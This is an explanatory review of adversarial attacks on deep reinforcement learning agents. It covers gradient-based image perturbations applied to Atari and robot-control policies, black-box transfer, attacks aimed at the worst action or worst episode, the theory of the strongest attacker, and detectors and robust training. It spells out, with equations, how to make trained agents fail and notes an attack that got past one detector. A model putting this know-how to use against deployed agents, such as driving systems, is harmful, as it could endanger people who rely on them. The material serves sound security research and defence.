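# Attack goals, budgets and timing for deep reinforcement learning agents

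## What did an attack on a classifier mean, and what changes for an agent?

An adversarial attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent is a deliberate disturbance, usually of what the agent observes, that makes it act badly. The agent is a neural network that has learned by trial and error to earn reward in a task, such as playing a video game or steering a car, and it acts over hundreds or thousands of steps. In 2017 and 2018, researchers attacked such agents with techniques that others had designed to make image classifiers mislabel pictures. The techniques worked almost at once, but the definitions that came with them didn't suit agents well. A classifier takes one picture and gives one answer, so it was clear enough what the attacker wanted, how much tampering was too much and whether the attack had worked. For an agent, researchers had to define all three again and also decide when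 to interfere, a question that doesn't arise for a single picture.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture, in the form of a long list of pixel values, and returns a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could alter a correctly labelled picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the network would then return a wrong label. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. To make one, they chose a label l in advance and searched for the smallest change r that would lead the network f to give that label to the picture x, while every one of the m pixel values stayed within its valid range:

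minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

In one set of demonstrations the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that the digits were barely readable, and a classifier still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although their distortion was roughly a sixteenth as large. Adversarial pictures built against one digit classifier also fooled others with different designs or settings, on 2% to 87% of the pictures depending on the pair of classifiers. Researchers call this transfer, and it matters a good deal to an attacker who can't look inside the network.

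Searching for the smallest change is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It starts from the loss J(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on picture x when the right label is y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

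η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), x′ = x + η

Here η is the perturbation and x′ is the altered picture. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses at every update.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude step works by starting with a linear function, wᵀx, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by wᵀη, and setting η = ε · sign(w) makes every pixel's change move the output in the same direction. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the output moves by εmn. For 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the output moves by 10, although no pixel changes by more than 0.01. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same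 method to work, and their results support this. An ε of 0.007 was enough to make a strong image classifier label a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon". On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered pictures.

The step is not the best attack available. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the step's designers wanted speed rather than the smallest possible perturbation. Speed matters a lot for agents because they choose actions many times a second and each observation needs its own perturbation. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, thought a one-step attack might be the only feasible choice in reinforcement learning.

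The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is known. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which is what ε limits in the fast gradient sign method. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, ℓ₁ is the sum of all the changes regardless of sign, and ℓ₀ (not strictly a norm) counts how many pixels have changed. For example, a common input format for agents that play Atari games is 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Moving each number by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in ℓ∞, 1.68 in ℓ₂ and about 282 in ℓ₁, which would look like a faint haze on a screen if it were visible at all. An attacker with the same ℓ₁ limit could instead turn 282 black pixels white and leave the rest of the input unchanged.

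### What the attacker wanted, and knew

By 2016 the literature on classifiers had two main goals. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the label, and the fast gradient sign method needs only a change of sign to serve, since the attacker now lowers the loss for the chosen label t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

Untargeted attacks are easier, as Yuan and colleagues note, because more outcomes count as success. (With only two labels the goals coincide.)

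Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, drew up a finer list of four goals:

- Confidence reduction makes the network less sure of its answer.
- Misclassification changes the answer to any other label.
- Targeted misclassification produces an input that receives a chosen label, and the input may be mere speckle that resembles nothing.
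- Source/target misclassification starts from a particular input, say a picture of a 3, and gets the network to label it as a chosen digit.

Their own attack could make the network classify a handwritten digit as any other digit, with a 97% success rate and about 4% of the input altered on average. All four goals concern the network's output on a single input. None refers to what happens after that output, and goals for attacking a classifier don't need to.

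Papernot and colleagues also ranked attackers by what they know. The highest-ranked attacker has the training data and the complete network. A lower-ranked attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, and the lowest-ranked has only a collection of input-answer pairs. Most authors use just two categories, white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows the network's design and weights and can therefore compute the gradient, which the fast gradient sign method requires. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can still use the method through transfer, by training a separate network on the same task, computing the perturbation against that network, and feeding the result to the target.

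All these attacks happen at test time, after training has fixed the weights. Papernot and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both exclude tampering with the training process from their scope. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still separates "evasion" attacks on finished models from "poisoning" attacks on training. Agents are vulnerable during training in a distinctive way, because they gather their training data by acting, and attacks of this kind also appeared early.

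### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. One complete run is an episode. The observation can differ from the state. In Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the state is the internal memory of the game emulator, and the agent receives only the picture on the screen.

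The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The return from step t onwards is

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 today. With γ = 1 the return is simply the total score. A policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It therefore includes consequences that may be a long way off. In Atari games, feedback about an action can arrive thousands of steps later.

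Early attacks mostly targeted a few learning algorithms, two of which need explaining. The first is the deep Q-network (DQN), from the 2013 Atari paper. It takes the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and outputs an estimated Q-value for each available action. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, each estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Successive frames are too alike to learn from in order, so the algorithm stores the most recent million and trains on random samples of them. DQN beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

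*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the other algorithm, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). A3C drops the store of old frames and runs many copies of the agent in parallel, so that their experience is varied from the start. Its network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of how much return the current state is worth. Training raises an action's probability if it leads to more return than estimated and lowers it if it leads to less. These action probabilities have the same form as a classifier's probabilities over labels, whereas DQN's outputs are estimates of future reward, which need some conversion before a classifier attack can use them.

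*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five places where an attacker could break into this loop: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Observations were the natural place to start in 2017, because a game-playing agent's observations are pictures and tools for attacking pictures already existed.

### Where the comparison fails

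*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) explains why a policy network's resemblance to a classifier, with screens as inputs and actions as labels, is misleading.

An agent's observations don't come with correct labels. Every training picture for a classifier comes with its answer, but an agent has only rewards, which don't specify what it should have done at each step. The formula for the fast gradient sign method still needs a label, y. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which presented the first attack on trained policies, used the action the policy already rated highest, on the assumption that the policy plays well. That is sensible for a strong player, but pushing a weak one off its preferred action could just as easily help it. In either case, a "wrong" action now means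 an action other than the one the agent would have taken, which is not necessarily a mistake.

Wrong actions also differ in how much they lower the agent's score. Lin and colleagues give an example from Pong, the table-tennis game. When the ball is about to reach the agent's side, a small perturbation that changes the action from up to down makes the agent miss it. When the ball is far from the paddle, a perturbation does not lower the score. A classifier's error rate would count a wrong action the same in both cases.

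An agent's error rate under attack can be a poor measure of the damage. Suppose a car takes 1,000 steps to reach its destination, and the agent driving it earns one point for arriving and nothing for crashing. One attacker changes the agent's action at 900 steps along a straight, empty road, each time replacing holding steady with a turn of the wheel too slight to take the car out of its lane. The error rate is 90%, which would be a good result for an attack on a classifier, but the car still arrives and the agent earns its point. Another attacker changes only the last action, at a bend just before the destination, and the car crashes into a ditch with an error rate of 0.1%.

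Lin and colleagues therefore judged an attack by how much it reduced the agent's reward. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes an attacker who aims to minimise the agent's total discounted reward, though it allows for other aims.

An agent that turns left instead of right also changes everything it observes afterwards, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modeled this formally in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The attacker is a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), drawn from a permitted set of nearby states. The agent chooses its action from the false state, π(a | ν(s)), but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state. In their example, an error in a car's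 GPS position doesn't change where the car is, but it may cause the car to steer into a wall.

They also built a toy environment with three states, in which an attacker who mixes up the observations reduces an otherwise optimal policy's reward to zero. An agent that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores its observations. A policy that is optimal without an attacker can therefore do worse than random actions when it is attacked.

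This makes the attack itself a problem of acting over time. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) formulates this problem for an attacker who knows both the environment and the policy. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and its reward at each step is the negative of the agent's reward. An attacker who solves this problem may pass up a little damage now to lead the agent to a state where it can lose much more. An image attack applied separately to each frame can find such a plan only by luck, because it optimizes each perturbation only for the current loss.

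The difference between classifiers and agents affects defenses as well as terminology. The standard defense for classifiers is adversarial training, which mixes perturbed inputs into the training data. When Zhang and colleagues applied the plain version to agents, in most environments it either made training unstable and the agent worse, or gave little protection against strong attacks. Their result covers only the plain version, and they got better protection from a method designed for agents.

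The last difference is that an attacker can choose when to act. With a single picture, the only choice is whether to alter it. In an episode of L steps, the attacker decides at each step whether to interfere, which makes 2ᴸ possible schedules, as Lin and colleagues point out. The 1,000-step drive has about 10³⁰¹, far too many to try. Scoring each step separately isn't enough to find the best schedule, since an attack at step 10 can change what the agent observes at every later step. Rewards in many tasks are sparse, so attacking at most steps may gain little, and each extra perturbation is another chance for someone to notice. Huang and colleagues used the simplest schedule and attacked at every step.

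## What happened when the image attack was repeated at every step?

Huang and colleagues slightly altered every observation before it reached the network as trained policies played Atari games. It wasn't obvious that this would work. A classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, but an agent collects its own training data, so two agents that learn the same game from different random starting weights may meet different situations and develop quite different networks. One learning algorithm might produce more robust policies than another, and a perturbation computed against one agent might not affect another. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for attacks and defenses, calls the experiment the first systematic demonstration that trained policies are vulnerable. A concurrent study, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), also found that the fast gradient sign method worked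 on agents, with far smaller perturbations than random noise needed.

### Finding a label

Huang and colleagues put the policy's preferred action, a*, in place of the missing label, so the loss that the attacker raises is

J(θ, x) = −log π(a* | x)

Raising this loss makes a* less likely. Researchers who attacked classifiers had already used the same substitute when they didn't have the true label. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) also used it in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assuming that training had gone reasonably well.

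The formula applies directly to the action probabilities of A3C. It also applies directly to those of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), another algorithm in the experiment, which limits how much the policy can change in each round of training. DQN needed an extra step because a DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, which amounts to giving that action a probability of 1 and every other action 0. A tiny change to a pixel doesn't alter these probabilities unless it changes which action the agent chooses. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every observation, so the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the pixels.

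Huang and colleagues got round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that vary smoothly:

p(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b)

For example, the softmax turns Q-values of 5, 4 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Any small change in a Q-value then changes the loss a little, so the gradient is useful. Only the attacker uses the softmax, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

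### Three perturbations for one ε

Huang and colleagues also varied the norm that limits the perturbation. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓJ and d for the number of values in the observation. The three versions are:

- ℓ∞: η = ε · sign(g), which moves every value by ε.
- ℓ₂: η = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂, which moves values in proportion to their gradients.
- ℓ₁: the attacker has a total of εd to spend, and pushes the values with the largest gradients to their maximum or minimum until it runs out.

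The factors √d and d put the three on a common scale. Moving all d values by ε produces a perturbation of size ε√d in ℓ₂ and εd in ℓ₁, so those became the limits for the other two versions. For an Atari observation, with its 28,224 values, an ε of 0.001 allows an ℓ₂ size of 0.168 or an ℓ₁ total of about 28. The ℓ₁ total is enough to turn some 28 values from black to white, about one in a thousand, while the rest stay as they were. (A grey value has less room to move and uses up less of the total.)

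This scaling favors the ℓ₁ attacker, because any perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit is also within the ℓ₂ limit, and any within the ℓ₂ limit is also within the ℓ₁ limit, but not the other way round. If the network were exactly linear, as the method assumes, the ℓ₁ version would always raise the loss at least as much as the other two.

### What the attack did to the scores

The four games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and each of the three algorithms, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept at most three of the five, and only those that performed within 80% of the maximum score over the last ten rounds of training. Each result is the average undiscounted return over ten episodes. All the policies had the same network design, so design can't explain any difference between the algorithms.

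Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Rounding would remove a change that small from an ordinary image file, which stores 256 levels of brightness about 0.004 apart. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker would have to insert the perturbation inside the agent's software, after the image had been converted to decimal numbers. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses a norm-limited attack as a baseline on Pong, with a limit of 1/255, or one level of brightness.

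For the same ε, the ℓ₁ version did the most damage, as expected from the scaling. It is also the easiest to understand by eye. In one Pong example, the best ℓ₁ perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. A person watching the altered screen could see the extra ball, so the ℓ₁ version suits an attacker who doesn't need to stay hidden. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) later took the idea further, with attacks that change only a few pixels in a few selected frames.

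DQN policies were more fragile than the other two kinds, especially under ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is less certain than the main result. Only one A3C policy for Seaquest was good enough to keep, so the comparison with A3C on that game depends on a single network. Lin and colleagues, who computed perturbations with a slower, stronger method, also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their five games, though not in Pong. A3C generally plays Atari games better than DQN, and they suggested that stronger agents may be harder to attack.

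In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) later confirmed the main result with larger perturbations. They attacked agents trained with DQN and two newer algorithms, A2C and PPO. A2C is an actor-critic method like A3C, and PPO, like TRPO, keeps each new policy close to the old one. With ε = 0.01, attacking at every step lowered a DQN agent's score on Pong from 21, a perfect win, to −21, the worst possible loss. On Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the DQN agent's score fell from 34 to 0. Of the nine combinations of game and algorithm, only the PPO agent on Freeway kept any of its performance at that ε.

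### How much access the attacker needed

In the basic version, the attacker knows the policy's weights and can rewrite the agent's memory. The attacker needs this access to memory because the attack computes a new perturbation at every step for all four frames of an Atari agent's input, and three of those frames are already stored. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) objected in *CopyCAT* that an attacker is unlikely to have this power, and they limited their own attack to the incoming frame. Tekgul and colleagues argued that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory does not need adversarial perturbations.

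Later research therefore places stricter limits on the attacker. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that learn an internal model of their environment. The attacker knows the weights but may change only the current image, not the agent's internal state, and must finish each perturbation before the next step.

Speed was a smaller problem. Tekgul and colleagues measured about 1.3 milliseconds per perturbation against the DQN agent on Pong, with roughly 16 milliseconds available. Hussenot and colleagues had doubted that an attacker could compute a new gradient at every step in real time.

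Huang and colleagues also tested black-box attackers, who couldn't see the target's weights and relied on transfer from a policy they had trained on the same game. In the easier case, the attackers knew the target's training algorithm, its settings and the network design, but not the random starting weights. In the harder case, they didn't know the algorithm or its settings either. Huang and colleagues tried every pairing of the policies they had kept.

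Perturbations worked best when the attacker had full access to the target policy, less well when they came from another policy trained with the same algorithm, and worst when they came from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even in the worst case, they lowered the return substantially in most games, particularly at larger values of ε. The ℓ₁ version weakened the least. For most combinations of game and algorithm, it did nearly as much damage using a policy trained with a different algorithm as it did with full access.

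An attacker of this kind still needs a copy of the game to train on. Inkawhich and colleagues thought this was unrealistic and dropped the requirement. Their attackers could see the frames the agent saw and, in some versions, its actions or rewards. One attacker trained a network to imitate the agent's actions and computed perturbations against that network. On four Atari games, against both DQN and PPO agents, this worked about as well as training a full substitute agent. Another attacker saw only the frames and learned to predict the next one. It usually did less damage, but on Breakout it roughly matched the others, although it had no information about the agent's goal. The target agents had been trained with random noise, because agents trained without it were vulnerable to random noise as well as to attacks.

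Perturbations can also carry over from one game to another. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation from a single state of one Atari game and added it to every observation in a different game. In half of the six games, a perturbation from another game did at least as much damage as one from the game itself. Korkmaz concluded that the weakness comes partly from the games, which lead different agents to rely on the same fragile features. Perturbations computed against ordinary agents also worked on agents whose training was meant to make them robust. On Pong, one such agent's score fell to what it would have been if the agent had chosen the worst action at every step, but on RoadRunner a robust agent's score fell by only about 40% of the possible drop.

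### What stayed the same as for pictures

Huang and colleagues judged their attack by the agent's return, but they did not use reward to compute the perturbation. The attacker treats each observation as a separate image to be misclassified. The perturbation at step 10 depends only on the observation at step 10, not on what the attacker plans to do at step 11.

The loss also ignores what the replacement action will cost. For a DQN agent, working out the gradient of the loss gives

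∇ₓJ = Σ_b p(b | x) · (∇ₓQ(x, b) − ∇ₓQ(x, a*))

so each alternative action b counts in proportion to its own probability. Take the Q-values of 5, 4 and 1 again. The action worth 4 counts about twenty times as much as the action worth 1. Other things being equal, the attacker pushes the agent towards its second choice, which costs it 1 point of expected return, when the worst action would have cost it 4. Later attackers aimed for the worst action directly.

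Lin and colleagues named this approach the uniform attack and called it preliminary. They objected that it ignores the correlation between successive observations, and that an attacker who interferes at every step is more likely to be caught.

Korkmaz's results support the first objection. In a James Bond game, perturbations computed afresh at each step caused only about 10% of the possible drop in score, while a single perturbation added to every observation caused about 61%. The fresh perturbations pushed the agent towards different actions in different states, but the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles. An attacker who optimizes each step separately can therefore end up causing wrong actions that do little harm together. However, the fresh perturbations lowered the score more on the game TimePilot, and with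 another way of computing perturbations they did so in most of the games.

The objection about detection was only an argument at first, but the same first author helped test it later in 2017. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. Their detector compares the policy's action probabilities for the predicted frame with those for the frame it received, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. On five Atari games, with half the steps under attack and ε = 0.003, it generally did better than three detectors designed for single images. The agent could also act on the predicted frame, and it kept a good score even when a large share of the steps were under attack. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector.

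When Tekgul and colleagues added this defense to their DQN agent on Pong, it completely stopped the step-by-step attack, and the score went back from −21 to 21. But one of the attacks they tried that reused a precomputed perturbation at every step still held the defended agent to −21. Both attacks interfered at every step, so the number of attacked steps can't alone explain why the defense stopped only one of them.

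## Which wrong actions cost an agent reward?

The uniform attack ignores how much reward the agent loses by taking the replacement action. By the end of 2017, researchers had begun to design perturbations that account for this loss. Their goal was reward degradation, which means lowering the agent's return by causing whichever wrong actions achieve it.

### The action with the least value

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) defined an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst possible action in its current state, meaning the action with the lowest Q-value. They pointed out that image classification has no equivalent, since no label counts as the worst. The definition relies on the agent's Q-values being roughly right, so it suits a well-trained agent.

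Huang and colleagues' attack discourages the best action but leaves open what takes its place. If a_w is the worst action, Pattanaik and colleagues' attacker instead lowers

J(s) = −log π(a_w | s)

which makes the worst action more likely. In classifier terms this is a targeted attack, with the Q-values picking the target. A softmax again turns Q-values into probabilities, and the direction that raises log π(a_w | s) fastest is

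Σ_b p(b | s) · (∇Q(s, a_w) − ∇Q(s, b))

The attacker therefore raises the worst action's Q-value relative to all the others, especially the action the agent currently prefers. With the earlier Q-values of 5, 4 and 1, the new loss pushes the agent toward the action worth 1 instead of the one worth 4.

A higher probability for the worst action doesn't mean that the agent will take it. A small perturbation may leave the best action on top or lift the second-best one instead. Pattanaik and colleagues therefore added a check:

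1. Compute the gradient of J and scale it to length 1.
2. Starting from the true observation, take several steps of random length against the gradient. Each one gives a candidate for the false observation.
3. For each candidate, find the action that the agent would take on seeing it.
4. Look up the Q-value of that action in the true state, and keep the candidate with the lowest value.

The last step uses the true state because the agent's action takes effect there. For comparison, they also tried two other attacks. The "naive" attack keeps the check but uses random noise instead of the gradient. The other follows the gradient for the same number of steps and uses the final point without checking it.

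They tested these attacks on Cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agents had learned with double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate Q-values. In both tasks, the gradient attack with the check lowered the reward most. Random noise with the check was second, followed by the gradient attack without the check and Huang and colleagues' attack, in no particular order.

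So random noise with a check worked better than a gradient with no check. Cart-pole has only two actions, so discouraging the better one is the same as encouraging the worse one. The new loss therefore can't explain the advantage there, but the check probably can. The check is also much easier to carry out in these tasks than in Atari games. A Cart-pole observation is four numbers and a Mountain Car observation is two, so a modest number of random samples covers the possible perturbations fairly well. The same number of samples wouldn't do so for an Atari observation, which has 28,224 numbers.

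Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked agents that computed Q-values without a deep network, using a learned weighted sum of radial basis functions, which are bell-shaped bumps spread over the space of observations. These agents resisted the attacks better than the double DQN agents. A possible reason, which remained a guess, is that the bumps blend smoothly, whereas a network of standard units is made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so a small change in the observation can flip the action. The resistance is hard to carry over to larger problems because the grid grows too quickly. The Cart-pole agent split each of the four numbers in its observation into three divisions, which makes 81 cells. Doing the same for an Atari screen would make an impossibly large grid.

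### The worst action and the worst episode

A Q-value includes future reward, but it is calculated on the assumption that the agent will follow its own policy, undisturbed, from the next step on. An attacker who plans to attack again later should therefore not rely on the lowest Q-value to identify the most damaging action.

Suppose an agent in state A can take a reward of 3 and stop, or move to state B, where it earns 5 if it acts well and loses 10 if an attacker fools it. With no discounting, the agent's Q-values at A are 3 for stopping and 5 for moving, so stopping is the least-valued action. An attacker who forces the agent to stop leaves it with a return of 3, while one who lets it move to B and attacks there leaves it with −10. The uniform attack also leaves the agent with 3, because it makes the agent stop at A and never reach B.

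Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar point with a small grid world. One cell ends the episode with a reward of +1 and another with −1. The best and worst routes both leave a certain cell in the same direction, so an attacker who always makes the agent's best action less likely also makes the worst outcome less likely.

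An attacker who can skip some steps may still be unable to cause the worst outcome without also choosing which wrong action the agent takes. In a second grid, the worst route requires one particular wrong action. If the attacker's method produces a different one, the attacker can only cause that action or leave the agent alone, and neither leads to the worst outcome.

An attacker needs the right values to choose a damaging action. Pattanaik and colleagues value the future as if later attacks will achieve nothing. Qiaoben and colleagues call this assumption pessimistic and propose an optimistic one, that the attacked agent will do about as badly as any agent could. In the example, a pessimistic attacker values B at 5 and an optimistic one values it at −10.

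The attack has two stages. The attacker first trains a "deceptive policy" in the same environment with the sign of the reward flipped, so that it learns to collect as little of the original reward as possible. Then, at each step, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim's action probabilities match those of the deceptive policy as closely as possible. All the planning happens in the first stage, and the second is an ordinary targeted attack on one observation at a time.

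The new attack cut a DQN agent's average score on the Atari game Qbert from 9,402 to 14, while an older attack in the style of Pattanaik and colleagues cut it to 158. On Space Invaders, the new attack cut the score from 509 to 0 and the older one cut it to 96. The gap was far wider in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. A four-legged robot called Ant scored 5,861 without an attack, 5,071 under the older attack and −841 under the new one.

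The two-stage attacker needs access to the environment for training, about a million steps for each Atari game. Its deceptive policy also plans as if the attacker could make the agent take any action, but the best plan depends on which actions the attacker can actually cause in each state. If the per-step budget is too small to fool the agent at B, the attacker still lets it go there and collect a reward of 5, when stopping it at A would have limited it to 3.

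### The attack as a decision problem

The state-adversarial decision process of Zhang and colleagues, from 2020, takes this limit into account. The false state ŝ must come from a permitted set N(s), which usually contains every observation within the per-step budget ε of the true state s. For an agent with a fixed policy π, let Ṽ(s) be the return to expect from state s under the strongest possible attacker. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

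Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in N(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The bracket contains the reward for this step and the discounted value of the next state. Using Ṽ for that value, rather than the ordinary V, assumes that the attacks will continue. The two sums average over the actions the agent may take on seeing ŝ and the next states s′ that may follow from the true state s. The minimum then selects the most damaging false state. Zhang and colleagues proved that starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the correct values.

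In the example, Ṽ(B) is −10 if some permitted observation fools the agent at B. Ṽ(A) is then the lower of 3 and −10, so the attacker lets the agent move on. If no permitted observation fools the agent at B, Ṽ(B) is 5, and the attacker should make the agent stop at A if possible.

Because the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem when the policy is fixed, a strongest attacker always exists under standard conditions, and it can work from the current state alone, without randomness or memory. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to attackers who can also change the true state, the actions and the rewards. They showed that the time needed to compute the best attack grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and of the victim's policy. Defense is much harder. With observation attacks allowed, even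 an approximately optimal defense is NP-hard to find, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. (Polynomial time is still no use for an exact attack on an Atari game, which has far too many possible screens to list.)

Zhang and colleagues' three-state example shows why the defender has the harder job. In each state the agent can stay or move, and moving takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 point for moving out of state 1 and 1 point for staying in state 2 or 3, with a discount factor of 0.99. Without an attacker, the best policy is to move in state 1 and stay in the other two. The agent then earns a point at every step, for a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

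An attacker who may show any state in place of any other can ruin this policy. In state 1 the attacker shows state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In states 2 and 3 the attacker shows state 1, so the agent moves and again earns nothing. These are the values of four policies under the strongest attacker:

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
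| Stay or move at random, 50% each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

None of the four policies, nor any other of this kind, is best from every starting state. To get 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay when it sees them. It must also always stay when it sees state 1, because otherwise the attacker would show it state 1 to make it move. But then it earns nothing from state 1, where the random policy is worth 50. So there isn't always an optimal stationary policy, meaning one fixed rule that depends only on the current observation and does best from every state.

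In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues still present this as a main result of the theory. The result doesn't rule out a good defense. Zhang and colleagues suggested policies that use past observations, or a less demanding definition of optimality.

They also proved a limit on the damage. Total variation distance, D_TV, measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The most that the strongest attacker can take from the agent's value in any state satisfies

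max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|. If permitted perturbations hardly change the agent's action probabilities, they can't cost it much. The random agent is the extreme case, with a distance of 0 and no loss.

The bound is very loose numerically. In the three-state example, α is 19,802, but the agent can never lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005. In practice, the bound motivated training agents whose actions change little under perturbation. On Pong, a DQN agent trained this way kept its perfect score of 21 under an attack that reduced an ordinary agent's score to −21.

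### When the critic misleads

An attacker who can't solve the Bellman equation exactly needs to estimate how much reward each action would lose. In many algorithms, a network called the critic learns such estimates during training, while another network, the actor, picks the actions. Pattanaik and colleagues used the critic to attack agents with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Continuous actions can't be listed and ranked, so the attacker follows the critic's gradient back through the actor to find an observation that leads to a low-valued action. An attack of this kind still appears in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

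Zhang and colleagues found an error in the original version of the attack. It minimised Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value of the agent's action in the false state ŝ. The agent is really in s, so the attacker should minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)). This correction made the attack more successful.

The corrected attack still depends on an accurate critic. If the critic has learned poorly, or its estimates change sharply when the action changes slightly, its gradient gives the attacker a useless direction. The agent needs the critic only during training, so an attacker may not have access to it. Algorithms such as PPO also learn only the value of a state, V(s), not of an action. An attacker who minimises V(ŝ) therefore finds an observation that looks like a bad situation but may not cause a bad action. For example, a driver who sees a false image of a crash ahead will brake, which does little harm on an empty road.

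Zhang and colleagues offered two attacks that don't use the agent's critic. For the robust Sarsa attack, the attacker watches the agent act and trains a new critic for its fixed policy, with a penalty on estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly. The maximal action difference attack uses no critic at all. The attacker looks for the false state that changes the agent's action most:

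maximise (π(s) − π(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s) − π(ŝ)) over ŝ in N(s)

Here π(s) is the agent's average action in state s, and Σ describes how much its actions vary at random.

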